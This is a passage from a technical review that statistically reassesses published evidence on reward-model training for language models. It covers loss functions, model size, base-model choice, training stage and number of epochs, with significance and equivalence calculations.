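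Annotators for Llama 2 rated each preference on a four-point scale, and Meta used the rating as a margin in the loss. The main text of *Llama 2* states that the margin improved the helpfulness reward model, especially where the two responses were easy to tell apart. It does not give the size of the gain or the number of runs, so the claim cannot be assessed. The improvement would also have been hard to establish with the test data available. Meta set aside 1,000 examples from each batch of annotations for testing. The final helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness test data, and at that accuracy two models may disagree on about 23% of pairs. The minimum detectable effect would then be 4.3 points on the test examples from one batch. With ten batches it would be 1.3 points, but larger for the subset of clearly different responses, where Meta saw most of the benefit.

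Meta dropped the term a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but again gives no figures. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that training on the strength of preferences never became standard practice.

Earlier comparisons of regression with Bradley–Terry confounded the loss with the data, because ratings and preferences came from different datasets. Wang and colleagues avoided this by collecting both for the same prompts and responses, and they trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The preference data contained 6,766 training pairs. For each loss, they report only their best RewardBench score across three learning rates and several checkpoints.

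Models trained from a new reward head scored 91.5 with both the plain and margin losses and 92.7 with the scaled loss. The lead of 1.2 points would be just significant between two fixed checkpoints, with a p-value of about 3%. With a seed standard deviation of 0.7, the p-value is about 23%. Although the plain and margin models tied overall, the margin model was 4.1 points better on Safety and 3.1 points worse on Reasoning. The choice of pairs is unlikely to explain differences that large, but the loss may not explain them either, because the plain model used a higher learning rate. When Wang and colleagues instead started the plain model from a trained regression model, at a third of that learning rate, its Safety score rose by 3.2 points and its Reasoning score fell by 2.5.

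Xie and colleagues tested both ways of using preference strength on smaller models, with differences in ratings as $m$. That makes four comparisons on RewardBench:

| Experiment | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, new reward head | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, from a regression model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma-2B | 72.3 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
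| Xie and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 75.2 | 74.2 | 74.8 |

On average, the margin loss is 0.5 points worse than the plain loss, and the scaled loss is 0.5 points better. If the four results behind each average are treated as independent, each average has a standard error of about 0.36 points, so neither is distinguishable from zero. The scaled loss did better in both 70B comparisons, where annotators had judged the strength of each preference directly. The scaled loss may need strength labels of that quality, but two single-run comparisons by one group are weak evidence for this.

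The comparison between regression and Bradley–Terry is also inconclusive. The best regression model scored 93.0, and the model trained with the scaled Bradley–Terry loss scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues infer that the choice between them does not matter much, but a gap of 0.3 points cannot support a conclusion that strong.

### Eight losses on one base model

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B on their 80,000 pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and with seven alternatives. Plain Bradley–Terry had the highest RewardBench score, 93.8. They describe it as consistently better than the others but report only one score per loss and no measure of spread.

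| Alternative | What it changes | Score | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Divides the reward difference by a constant | 93.7 | 0.1 | Unresolved |
| Focal | Gives more weight to pairs the model finds hard | 93.6 | 0.2 | Unresolved |
| Focal with penalty | Also discourages near-ties | 93.4 | 0.4 | Unresolved |
| Hinge | Ignores a pair once its gap in reward is wide enough | 93.3 | 0.5 | Unresolved |
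| Tempered log | Bends the logarithm the other way | 92.9 | 0.9 | Unresolved |
| Margin squared error | Pulls every gap towards one fixed value | 92.3 | 1.5 | Unresolved |
| Classification | Scores each response separately | 87.6 | 6.2 | Resolved |

The temperature row is a useful check on the others. A reward head can multiply all its outputs by any constant, so dividing the difference by a fixed temperature changes only the path that training takes, not which rankings the model can learn. Even so, the Chat score fell from 95.8 to 94.3, or by about 5 of the 358 pairs in that section. Evidently, a practically equivalent loss can shift the score in one section by 1.5 points.

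Only the classification loss is clearly worse than Bradley–Terry, mostly because of its Chat score. It scored 74.9 on Chat against Bradley–Terry's 95.8, a difference of about 75 pairs, though its 94.0 on Safety was the best of all eight losses. Across the three sections other than Chat, it trails by 1.2 points, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate for the 27B model, so the classification loss may also have scored lower because the settings suited Bradley–Terry.

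None of the seven alternative losses in the experiment showed a benefit large enough to notice. This is a reasonable basis for staying with the default, but it doesn't establish the order of the top five losses.

### Twelve thousand runs

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about classification. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so it does not need Bradley–Terry's probabilities or its built-in comparison. By this argument, a classifier that predicts whether a response will win, regardless of which response it is compared with, should do as well.

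Sun and colleagues compared training losses in more than 12,000 runs, varying the language model (six), the dataset (two), the way of sampling responses (three), the label noise (six levels), the type of reward model (three) and the number of labelled pairs (four), with five seeds. All combinations would give 12,960 runs, but each comparison has only five runs per loss. With five runs per loss, a t-test has 80% power only for differences of at least about two standard deviations across seeds. The design's strength is that it repeats the same comparison under many conditions. They found that classification generally did better, and that its advantage held at all four dataset sizes, from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs.

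The experiment used a larger "golden" reward model in place of human annotators and measured the golden reward of the best of 500 responses, not pairwise accuracy. The result therefore can't be assessed as a claim about pairwise accuracy, and no minimum detectable effect in percentage points applies to it. Using the same kind of model for both the labels and the final scores made the experiment cheap and controlled, but it left out whatever is peculiar to human annotators.

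Label noise may explain why this result differs from the Skywork result. Sun and colleagues simulated error rates from 5% to 38%. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and classification did better when more were. Liu and colleagues had filtered their data heavily, so their error rate should have been below 10%. The results could also differ because Sun and colleagues trained small networks and decision trees on embeddings instead of fine-tuning a whole language model, or because their responses to each prompt came from one model. Fine-tuning a large reward model with both losses at several noise levels would settle whether noise is the cause, but nobody seems to have done this.

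### The NormBT case

NormBT has better evidence than the other losses because Xie and colleagues trained it in four settings and repeated one comparison with five seeds. The four settings combined two base models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, with two training sets of 80,000 pairs. RewardBench averages rose by 1.3, 1.7, 1.5 and 1.2 points. Each gain alone is close to the threshold for comparing two checkpoints, which is about 1.6 points for models this weak.

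For the repeated comparison they trained ten models on 40,000 pairs, five with each loss:

| RewardBench section | Bradley–Terry | NormBT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.69 | 95.03 | +0.34 (±0.19) |
| Chat Hard | 37.48 | 38.00 | +0.52 (±0.40) |
| Safety | 75.11 | 74.95 | −0.16 (±0.49) |
| Reasoning | 65.34 | 70.50 | +5.16 (±2.13) |
| Average | 68.15 | 69.62 | +1.46 (±0.61) |

Reasoning supplies almost 90% of the average gain. On the other three sections together, NormBT gained about a quarter of a point.

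Whether these gains are significant depends on what the ± means. The table does not define it, but the caption of a figure showing the same ten models refers to standard errors, so that is the likeliest reading. The average gain is then 2.4 standard errors from zero, and so is the gain on Reasoning. The p-value still depends on whether the analyst compares two groups of five or pairs the runs by seed. It depends, too, on whether Reasoning was one of four sections that could have shown a gain. Multiplying its p-value by four is the simplest correction for that. These are the results:

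| Reading of the ± | Average | Reasoning | Reasoning, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, two groups of five | 4.4% | 4.2% | 17% |
| Standard error, paired by seed | 7.5% | 7.3% | 29% |
| Standard deviation of the paired differences | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2% |

So the same ten models can give p-values from under 1% to 29%. A table of the ten scores would have removed most of the ambiguity.

The correction for four sections is arguably too harsh. Xie and colleagues had a reason to expect the gain on Reasoning, where the paired responses are closest together in the model's representation. Their examples are programs that call a function on the wrong variable or return "E+" instead of "E". However, they measured those distances on RewardBench itself, so the prediction was not made blind. The four earlier settings are separate evidence. Reasoning gains there were 5.3, 5.2, 3.3 and 7.6 points,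 which give a p-value of about 1% if treated as four independent results.

If we allow for the coding problems that RewardBench repeats in six languages, two checkpoints at this level of accuracy would need to differ by about 2.8 points to be told apart. All four gains are larger than that, so the choice of test items is not the main worry either.

The gain on Reasoning is therefore probably real, and can be marked as resolved, but only for small models on this benchmark. The average gain of 1.5 points is mostly that gain divided by four, so it doesn't show a 1.5-point improvement on preference pairs in general.

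### A second test by other researchers

In September 2026, *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* independently tested several losses, which is a check most losses never get. The paper mainly studied soft labels, but it also trained ordinary hard-label models with every loss, using 99,926 pairs and three seeds per loss. The test set has 22,561 pairs and shares no prompts with the training data. Besides NormBT and BSR, the study included APLOT, which sets a separate margin for each pair, and DARM, which adds a term that teaches the model to match responses to their prompts.

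| Loss | Seed 7 | Seed 17 | Seed 29 | Mean accuracy | Mean size of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.32 | 74.88 | 74.55 | 74.58 | 1.49 |
| NormBT | 74.53 | 74.90 | 74.49 | 74.64 | 1.45 |
| BSR | 74.56 | 74.72 | 74.51 | 74.60 | 1.43 |
| APLOT | 73.78 | 73.79 | 73.62 | 73.73 | 1.27 |
| DARM | 73.42 | 73.40 | 73.90 | 73.57 | 1.28 |

NormBT and BSR score within 0.06 points of Bradley–Terry. The study also included a second set of Bradley–Terry models, trained for a different experiment with the same three seeds and schedule. These averaged 74.66, higher than the score for any loss in the table, and one of them differed by 0.35 points from the model in the first set with the same seed.

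Pooling the variances of the five losses gives a seed standard deviation of 0.21 points, much lower than in the T5 experiments. The difference between two three-run averages then has a standard error of 0.18 points from retraining. If two losses also disagree on 5% of pairs whatever the seed, the standard error rises to about 0.23 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.65 points. The deficits of APLOT and DARM, 0.9 and 1.0 points, are larger than this. They may reflect the setup more than the losses, since all five losses shared a learning rate and neither method's own authors tuned it.

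None of this refutes the gain on Reasoning. The backbone was DeBERTa-v3-base, a small model from before the current generation of chat models, and it may not represent code well enough for any loss to help. The test data also differed, with no section of nearly identical programs. Before overlapping prompts were removed, 89% of the test pairs came from two versions of UltraFeedback and the rest from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. If NormBT gained 5 points on 5% of the pairs and nothing on the rest, overall accuracy would rise by 0.25 points, too little for this experiment to detect.

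Both studies found little change on ordinary preference pairs. Xie and colleagues saw this outside Reasoning, and the later study saw it on data that is mostly general chat.

### No difference found is not the same as no difference

As in the example with 100 pairs, an experiment that finds no difference may simply be too small. An equivalence test can show that two losses are equally good, to within a chosen limit, by turning the usual question round. It assumes that the losses differ by at least some amount that matters, and asks whether the data can rule that out. The procedure has three steps:

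1. Before looking at results, choose the largest difference that would not affect the decision, for example one percentage point.
2. Compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy.
3. Declare the losses equivalent if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1.

The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One rules out that the new loss is better by a point or more, and the other rules out that it is worse by a point or more.

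The comparison of regression and Bradley–Terry losses on HelpSteer2-Preference, which found a gap of 0.3 points, fails this test. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points across seeds, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −1.3 to +1.9, so either loss could be more than a point better. Even without retraining noise, the interval would reach +1.2.

In the DeBERTa experiment, the difference between NormBT and Bradley–Terry was +0.06 points, with a standard error of 0.23 and a 90% interval from −0.36 to +0.48. On pairs like those, with that backbone, the two losses are therefore equivalent to within one point and, just barely, to within half a point. BSR gives nearly the same interval. These intervals are calculated from the published accuracies. The study's own equivalence tests checked whether soft labels reduce accuracy compared with hard labels under the same loss. They used a limit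 of one point and stricter intervals, corrected for several comparisons. All fifteen combinations of loss and soft label passed, though the interval for DARM with its original soft labels extended to +0.98.

Showing that two checkpoints are equivalent takes about as many test pairs as detecting a difference between them. If the checkpoints are equally accurate and disagree on 15% of pairs, an 80% chance of showing that their accuracies are within one percentage point of each other requires about 12,800 pairs, compared with 11,800 for detecting a one-point difference. A group that wants to justify keeping the simpler or less compute-intensive loss therefore also needs a large test set.

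### Where a loss could still matter

The best argument for new losses is that average accuracy can hide their effects. A loss designed for subtle errors will help on few pairs in a general test set, so its effect should be clearer on a benchmark of subtle errors. Xie and colleagues tested one NormBT model and one Bradley–Terry model on RM-Bench. NormBT gained 3.0 points on the hard pairs, where style favours the worse response, and lost 0.8 on the easy ones. Its score on the hard pairs was still 32.5%, well below chance. On RewardBench 2, the NormBT model scored 34.2 and the Bradley–Terry model 30.1. The 4.1-point gap is about three standard errors for a comparison of these two checkpoints, but each loss had only one training run, so the comparison doesn't measure variation between runs.

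BSR has a similar record. Hong and colleagues reported a gain on RM-Bench, but two other groups found none on broader tests. Xie and colleagues measured 72.23 with BSR and 72.25 without it on RewardBench, and in the DeBERTa comparison, scores with the two losses differed by 0.01 points. Neither group reran BSR on RM-Bench, so the original claim remains untested. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning the strength of preferences, reported a gain of 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, which equals the benchmark's minimum detectable effect at a discordance rate of 15%. The paper's intervals are not corrected for multiple tests, so they overstate the certainty of the result.

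Losses can also change the rewards without changing which response scores higher. *Llama 2* reports that the margin term split the rewards into two clusters, and that larger margins made the split more pronounced. In the DeBERTa comparison, the average margin under APLOT was 15% smaller than under Bradley–Terry.

That study also softened the labels, so that the target probability for the chosen response averaged 0.96 instead of 1, and measured how much the reward changed when someone lengthened or cut a response, changed its tone, or added words of agreement. One version softened all pairs from the same source equally, and another softened each pair according to how clear the preference seemed. Under Bradley–Terry, equal softening made the reward less sensitive to these edits than pair-by-pair softening did, by 3.0% of the average margin. Under NormBT, equal softening made it more sensitive,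 by 3.3%. The 95% interval for the contrast between the two losses, corrected for 30 comparisons, runs from 2.2% to 11.0%. This interval is rough because it rests on three seeds, but the direction was the same in all three for each loss. Accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of the hard-label models throughout.

A reward model's sensitivity to length and flattery matters when a policy trains against it, and pairwise accuracy on unedited responses would not have revealed this difference in sensitivity.

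A training loss could also improve calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match how often a response wins. Accuracy doesn't measure this, and the evidence for an improvement is less encouraging. The same study fitted a temperature to each model on some of the pairs and measured average log loss on the rest. Bradley–Terry had the lowest log loss at 0.514, followed by NormBT at 0.516, BSR at 0.517, APLOT at 0.529 and DARM at 0.531.

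Regression has an advantage apart from accuracy, which is that its scores keep the meaning of the ratings. A score of 4 on the HelpSteer2 scale means a perfectly helpful response, whatever the prompt. By contrast, the rewards from Wang and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a score of −15 was as likely to belong to a chosen response as to a rejected one. Wang and colleagues recommend regression for filtering training data by a fixed threshold and Bradley–Terry for reinforcement learning.

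## Comparisons of model size, base model and training length

Differences between model sizes, base models and training lengths tend to be larger than differences between loss functions, so more of the conclusions about them have statistical support, though fewer than it appears from the published tables.

### Size gaps in the T5 experiment

The T5 reward models from 2023 are long out of date but still useful, because Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 of each size and measured the spread between runs. The table shows how much accuracy rose with each step in size and, assuming normally distributed scores, the chance that one run of each size would put the two sizes in the right order.

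| Task | 220 to 770 million parameters | Right order | 770 million to 3 billion | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +3.5 | over 99.9% | +2.1 | 98% |
| Helpfulness | +1.8 | 99% | +0.7 | 83% |
| Agreement with source | +1.6 | 86% | +3.0 | 99% |

On summaries, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 69.3% in the first step, a gap nearly five times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. On helpfulness, it rose from 68.5% to 69.2% in the second step. The standard deviations across seeds for those two sizes are 0.4 and 0.6 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.6^2} \approx 0.72$ points, slightly more than the gap. A group that trained one model of each size would pick the wrong one about one time in six. It would need about eight runs per size to detect the gap with 80% power.

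Even 25 runs per size may not be enough to settle the helpfulness comparison, because they came from only five pretraining runs. If most of the variation is between pretraining runs, each size has closer to five independent models than 25. The p-value would then be about 6%, whereas it would be far below 1% if all 25 were independent.

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained one reward model on a larger T5, to act as a judge. It scored 79.5% on summaries, 8.1 points above the average 3-billion-parameter model. But it started from Google's public checkpoint, while the smaller ones started from models pretrained for the experiment, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

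### Why a trend can be clearer than its steps

Suppose a group trains seven reward models, each twice the size of the last, and every doubling adds 0.7 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a comparison of two neighbouring sizes has about 11% power. A line fitted through all seven scores does much better. With $x$ as the number of doublings and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of one score, the standard error of its slope is

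$$\text{SE}(\text{slope}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{28}} \approx 0.13 \text{ points per doubling}$$

The slope of 0.7 is more than five standard errors from zero. The data can therefore strongly support the claim that bigger models score higher without establishing that the 14-billion-parameter model beats the 7-billion-parameter one.

An interval on the slope requires a separately trained model at each size, and enough sizes to estimate the scatter around the line. The 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the estimate with seven sizes, 4.30 with four and 12.7 with three. All the models also share one test set, whose pairs may by chance be easier for large models. To allow for that, the analyst can resample the pairs, recompute every accuracy and refit the line each time.

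*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports RewardBench scores for reward models trained on the HelpSteer2 data. The reward models were trained from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, and three of the model families have four sizes each. The slopes and intervals below are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Family and loss | Scores, smallest to largest | Points per doubling | 95% interval |
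|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Bradley–Terry | 61.6, 66.6, 70.5, 76.1 | 3.7 | 2.7 to 4.7 |
| Qwen1.5, Bradley–Terry | 57.7, 60.8, 61.0, 65.1 | 1.8 | −0.1 to 3.8 |
| Falcon3, Bradley–Terry | 54.8, 58.8, 58.1, 57.7 | 0.9 | −2.6 to 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, regression | 59.0, 78.6, 80.8, 86.5 | 6.8 | −0.2 to 13.8 |

In the last row, the interval includes zero even though the largest model beats the smallest by 27.5 points. Most of the gain comes in the first step, so the scores don't lie on a straight line, and the formula treats the curvature as noise. Comparing the endpoints or fitting a curve would be better here. Four points are also very few, and the interval in the first row is narrow partly because its points happen to fall close to a line.

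### Scaling studies since 2025

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest scaling study, *WorldPM*. They took 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and used readers' votes as labels. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the pairs and tracked the test loss during training.

The effect of more training depended on the kind of test. On three sets of responses with planted errors or off-topic answers, the loss fell steadily at every model size. On six sets with checkable answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 72-billion model improved on all six. On three sets of subjective preferences, more training did not help at any size.

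These curves come from one run per size, so the points along each curve are not independent. During the 72-billion run, the training loss suddenly dropped after about 12.6 million pairs, which Wang, Lin and colleagues call a "moment of epiphany". One run cannot show whether another seed would produce the same drop. The test loss can also rise without the rankings getting worse, because the loss on each error grows if the model becomes overconfident on unfamiliar data.

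For the subjective sets, Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the labels favour style. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length, ranking 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen response was longer and only 57% when it was shorter. With more training, accuracy rose on the pairs with a shorter chosen response and held steady on the others. A test set whose labels favour long answers penalises that improvement, so its label errors are biased against models trained for longer. When Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on human preferences, but more training data still brought no gain.

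They also fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models, without the StackExchange stage, on three preference datasets, which allows a direct comparison of accuracy across model sizes. "Human votes" is the PPE set from Chatbot Arena, and "checkable answers" is the average of PPE's five correctness benchmarks. All scores are adjusted for style.

| Fine-tuning data | Human votes, 7B | 72B | Gap | Checkable answers, 7B | 72B | Gap |
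|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 63.3 | 64.8 | +1.4 | 64.4 | 65.5 | +1.1 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 63.2 | 65.1 | +1.9 | 64.2 | 68.0 | +3.8 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 | 66.2 | 68.1 | +2.0 | 68.3 | 73.5 | +5.2 |

On human votes, a tenfold increase in parameters adds less than two points on average, or about half a point per doubling. This is close to the T5 models' gain of about 0.7 points per doubling on helpfulness, despite the change in technology. If about 12,000 of the votes are not ties, each of the three gaps is large enough to distinguish the two checkpoints. Detecting the effect of a single doubling would take about 31 runs per size if the standard deviation across seeds is 0.7 points.

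On checkable answers, the benefit of a larger model seems to grow with the amount of fine-tuning data. The 1.1-point gap is too small to detect reliably. Even if the five pairs for each question always agree, which raises the minimum detectable effect to about 2.7 points, the other two gaps exceed it. But the datasets also differ in quality, and each result comes from a single run.

The StackExchange stage raised accuracy on human votes in all six comparisons (two sizes, three datasets), by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Six gains out of six would have a p-value of 3% if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't quite, because they share a test set and only two StackExchange models. The paper reports its gains as percentages of the starting score, so a gain of 1.6 points appears as 2.5%.

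A later study gives a formula for the value of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the use of a reward model as picking the best of many random draws. Suppose each response's true reward comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, of which a share $p$ suit a given prompt. The expected maximum of $n$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so a policy that learns only from the comparisons cannot gain more than about

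$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

To test this, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They measured the reward that the large model gave to best-of-N responses, not pairwise accuracy. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance across ten data sizes $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, one in $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3%, and a straight line in $M$ 57.1%.

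The experiment clearly shows diminishing returns, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. Between 600 and 300,000 pairs, $\sqrt{\log M}$ departs from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most about 4% of its total rise, so distinguishing the two takes very precise scores. Aouad and colleagues could not distinguish them at 0.6 billion parameters, but at 1.7 and 4 billion their tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$, with p-values below 5%. However, the ten points for each model appear to be stages of one training run, in which case the tests do not account for variation between runs. Each update used 600 pairs, so the model was updated once on the smallest dataset and 500 times on the largest. The curve therefore also reflects how long the model trained.

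The effect of adding training data depends on the data's quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes training a separate reward model on each of almost all the popular open preference datasets, and another on all of them combined. None did as well as a model trained on the project's own curated mixture. By contrast, Malik and colleagues found that combining two datasets, both already selected for quality, beat using the better one alone for all five 7- and 8-billion-parameter base models they tried, by 1.5 to 8.8 points on RewardBench 2.

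Their leaderboard also includes Skywork-Reward-V2 models of several sizes. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 2.9 points for the Qwen3-based models, and going from 3 to 8 billion added 9.4 points for the Llama-based ones. The second gap is hard to interpret because the 8-billion Llama-based model agreed unusually often with labels that an audit had flagged as wrong. That model also scored 7.6 points higher than the best ordinary 70-billion model on the leaderboard, so size does not make up for differences in data.

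### The choice of base model

Most reward models near the top of RewardBench in December 2024 started from a Llama 3 model. Ahrabian and colleagues asked whether Llama 3 was a good default. For each of their 40 base models, they tried ten learning rates and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The table gives the highest-scoring alternative in each size group and its lead over Llama in points.

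| Size group | Llama model | Best with Bradley–Terry | Lead | Best with regression | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | 14.3 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.8 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6 | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 |
| Over 6 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | Gemma-2-9B | 4.9 |

The paper's headline figure, a gain of "up to 14%", seems to be the 14.3 points in the first row. As a percentage of Llama's score, it would be 26%. (Gemma-2-2B also has twice as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B, so part of the lead is a size effect.)

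The choice of test pairs can't explain leads this large, since a gap of about two points is enough to separate two checkpoints on RewardBench at these accuracies. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because Ahrabian and colleagues report no repeated runs and describe Bradley–Terry training as unstable. Falcon3-10B, for example, scored 85.9 with regression but only 57.7 with Bradley–Terry, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. Some of the leads in the Bradley–Terry column may therefore reflect which base models happened to train well. A 14.3-point lead would still be significant if the standard deviation across seeds were 5 points, but the 3.1-point lead would be significant only if it were below about 1 point.

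Regression gives smaller leads in the same direction in every group, so Llama was probably not the best starting point for this training data. This doesn't show that Qwen is better in general. Malik and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on RewardBench 2 and found Llama ahead by 5.7 points with one dataset and 6.0 with another, but Qwen ahead by half a point with both datasets combined. The first two gaps are too large to be explained by the test items. The base model matters a great deal, but its effect depends on the data, and a ranking made with 7,000 pairs may not hold with 350,000.

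Trying every base model takes a lot of compute (the 40-model study used about 4,500 GPU-hours), so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a faster way to choose one. Many standard benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with the reward model scores, but their top five or ten models overlapped poorly with the best reward models. A benchmark can therefore separate strong base models from weak ones without identifying the best of the strong ones. The correlations are also less certain than they would be with 40 independent models, because 11 of the 40 are Qwen models that probably share much of their training data.

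All 40 base models date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since replaced most of them. The size of the effect still carries over to newer models, which justifies testing two or three candidate base models first.

### Later training stages of the same model

Reward models can also be built on different training stages of the same base model. The developers of Tulu 3 released versions of it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a reward model), and after reinforcement learning (RL). Malik and colleagues built reward models on all three and describe their average scores (68.2, 68.7 and 68.7) as very similar. But they see "interesting per-domain separations" that match the abilities of the underlying models. Most domains improve and Safety falls after SFT.

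Converted to items, the differences look like this:

| Domain | Items | SFT | DPO | RL | RL minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 348 | 357 | 363 | +15 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 62 | 62 | 64 | +2 |
| Math | 183 | 106 | 115 | 113 | +7 |
| Safety | 450 | 404 | 387 | 389 | −15 |
| Focus | 495 | 440 | 423 | 420 | −20 |

(Ties is missing because its score is not a count. It was 60.6, 64.0 and 62.8.)

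Across these five domains, the SFT version gets 1,360 items right, the DPO version 1,344 and the RL version 1,349. The later stages have higher published averages only because small domains such as Math and Ties are weighted the same as large ones.

If the discordance rate in each domain is $p(1-p)$, the p-values for the difference between the RL and SFT versions are about 11% for Factuality, 29% for Math, 3% for Safety and 0.8% for Focus. After correction for the five domains, only the fall in Focus remains significant, with a p-value of 4%, and the paper's explanation doesn't mention it. The Math result doesn't fit the explanation well either, because the RL stage trained specifically on mathematics, yet the reward model built on it got two fewer Math items right than the one built on the DPO stage.

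The ranking of the three stages by average score also changes with the training data. They scored 63.5, 62.0 and 62.5 with the Tulu preference data alone, and 66.7, 66.0 and 65.2 with the Skywork data alone. SFT came first both times, while the other two stages swapped places. SFT had an advantage because each figure is the best run for its combination, and most of the tuning runs used the SFT version.

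Ahrabian and colleagues found that scores fell more clearly on RewardBench: 84.2, 81.6 and 80.2 with regression, and 62.1, 58.6 and 58.8 with Bradley–Terry. They conclude that the stages after SFT reduce performance by 3 to 5% of the SFT score. The drops are large enough to separate the checkpoints, but they come from a small training set and one run per stage. Together, the two studies give no reason to prefer a later stage, and some reason to start from SFT when preference data is scarce.

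Skipping post-training altogether lowered scores on both benchmarks. Reward models that started from the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.2 to 72.8 for those built on its post-trained versions. On RewardBench with regression, those built on the raw model scored 72.9 and the others 80.2 to 84.2.

### One epoch or two

Malik and colleagues trained five configurations for one, two and three epochs. The table gives the change in points from one epoch to two. The Focus domain has its own column because so much of the change happened there. (The column headings in the published sweep are out of order, so the domains here follow the same models' rows in the main results.)

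| Base model | Data | Learning rate | Average | Focus | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | $1\times10^{-6}$ | +2.9 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | $3\times10^{-6}$ | +3.5 | +11.5 | +1.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | $2\times10^{-5}$ | −2.7 | −0.8 | −3.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | $3\times10^{-6}$ | +1.1 | +11.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | $3\times10^{-6}$ | +0.3 | +12.8 | −2.2 |

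Across the five pairs, the average change with a second epoch is +1.0, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to +4.1 and a p-value of about 40%. A sixth pair elsewhere in the paper, based on the RL stage of Tulu 3, went from 64.8 to 68.7. Including it raises the average to +1.5 and lowers the p-value to about 20%. So these experiments don't show that a second epoch helps in general.

Without the pair at the highest learning rate, the other five pairs all improved, by 2.3 points on average, with a p-value of about 3%. Excluding that pair is plausible because large updates make overfitting more likely, but the decision would be made after seeing that its score fell. The gain at the lowest learning rate may only mean that one epoch was too short at that rate. Two epochs at $1\times10^{-6}$ scored 60.1, while one epoch at $3\times10^{-6}$ scored 60.0 with half the compute.

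The domain scores moved much more than the averages. After the second epoch, the Qwen model got about 63 more items right in Focus, but about 43 fewer in Safety, 20 fewer in Factuality, 11 fewer in Math and 10 fewer in Precise Instruction Following. Its Ties score also rose a lot, and its average rose by 0.3. If changing only the number of epochs can shift Safety by 43 items, a 15-item difference between stages of Tulu 3 is weak evidence about what the model learned in those stages.

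The Focus score rose by 11 points or more in three of the five settings, so a second epoch probably helps reward models recognise off-topic answers. On the other five domains, the average change across all settings was −0.3 points.

Malik and colleagues claim only that training for more than one epoch can help "in some cases". Eight of their best eighteen models were trained for two epochs, but this count is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs used one epoch and how many used two. If they had tried each equally often and the choice made no difference, about nine of the eighteen would have had two. If only a quarter of the runs had used two epochs, eight would be more than expected, and the probability of at least that many would be about 6%. In either case, the count is evidence against the old rule that a second epoch ruins a reward model, because if the rule were true, two-epoch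 models would rarely have been among the best.

The evidence against a third epoch is somewhat stronger than the evidence for a second. Going from two epochs to three lowered the average in all five settings, by 0.1 to 3.1 points, with a p-value of about 0.06. Malik and colleagues left three-epoch training out of their later experiments.

### The choices ranked by effect and noise

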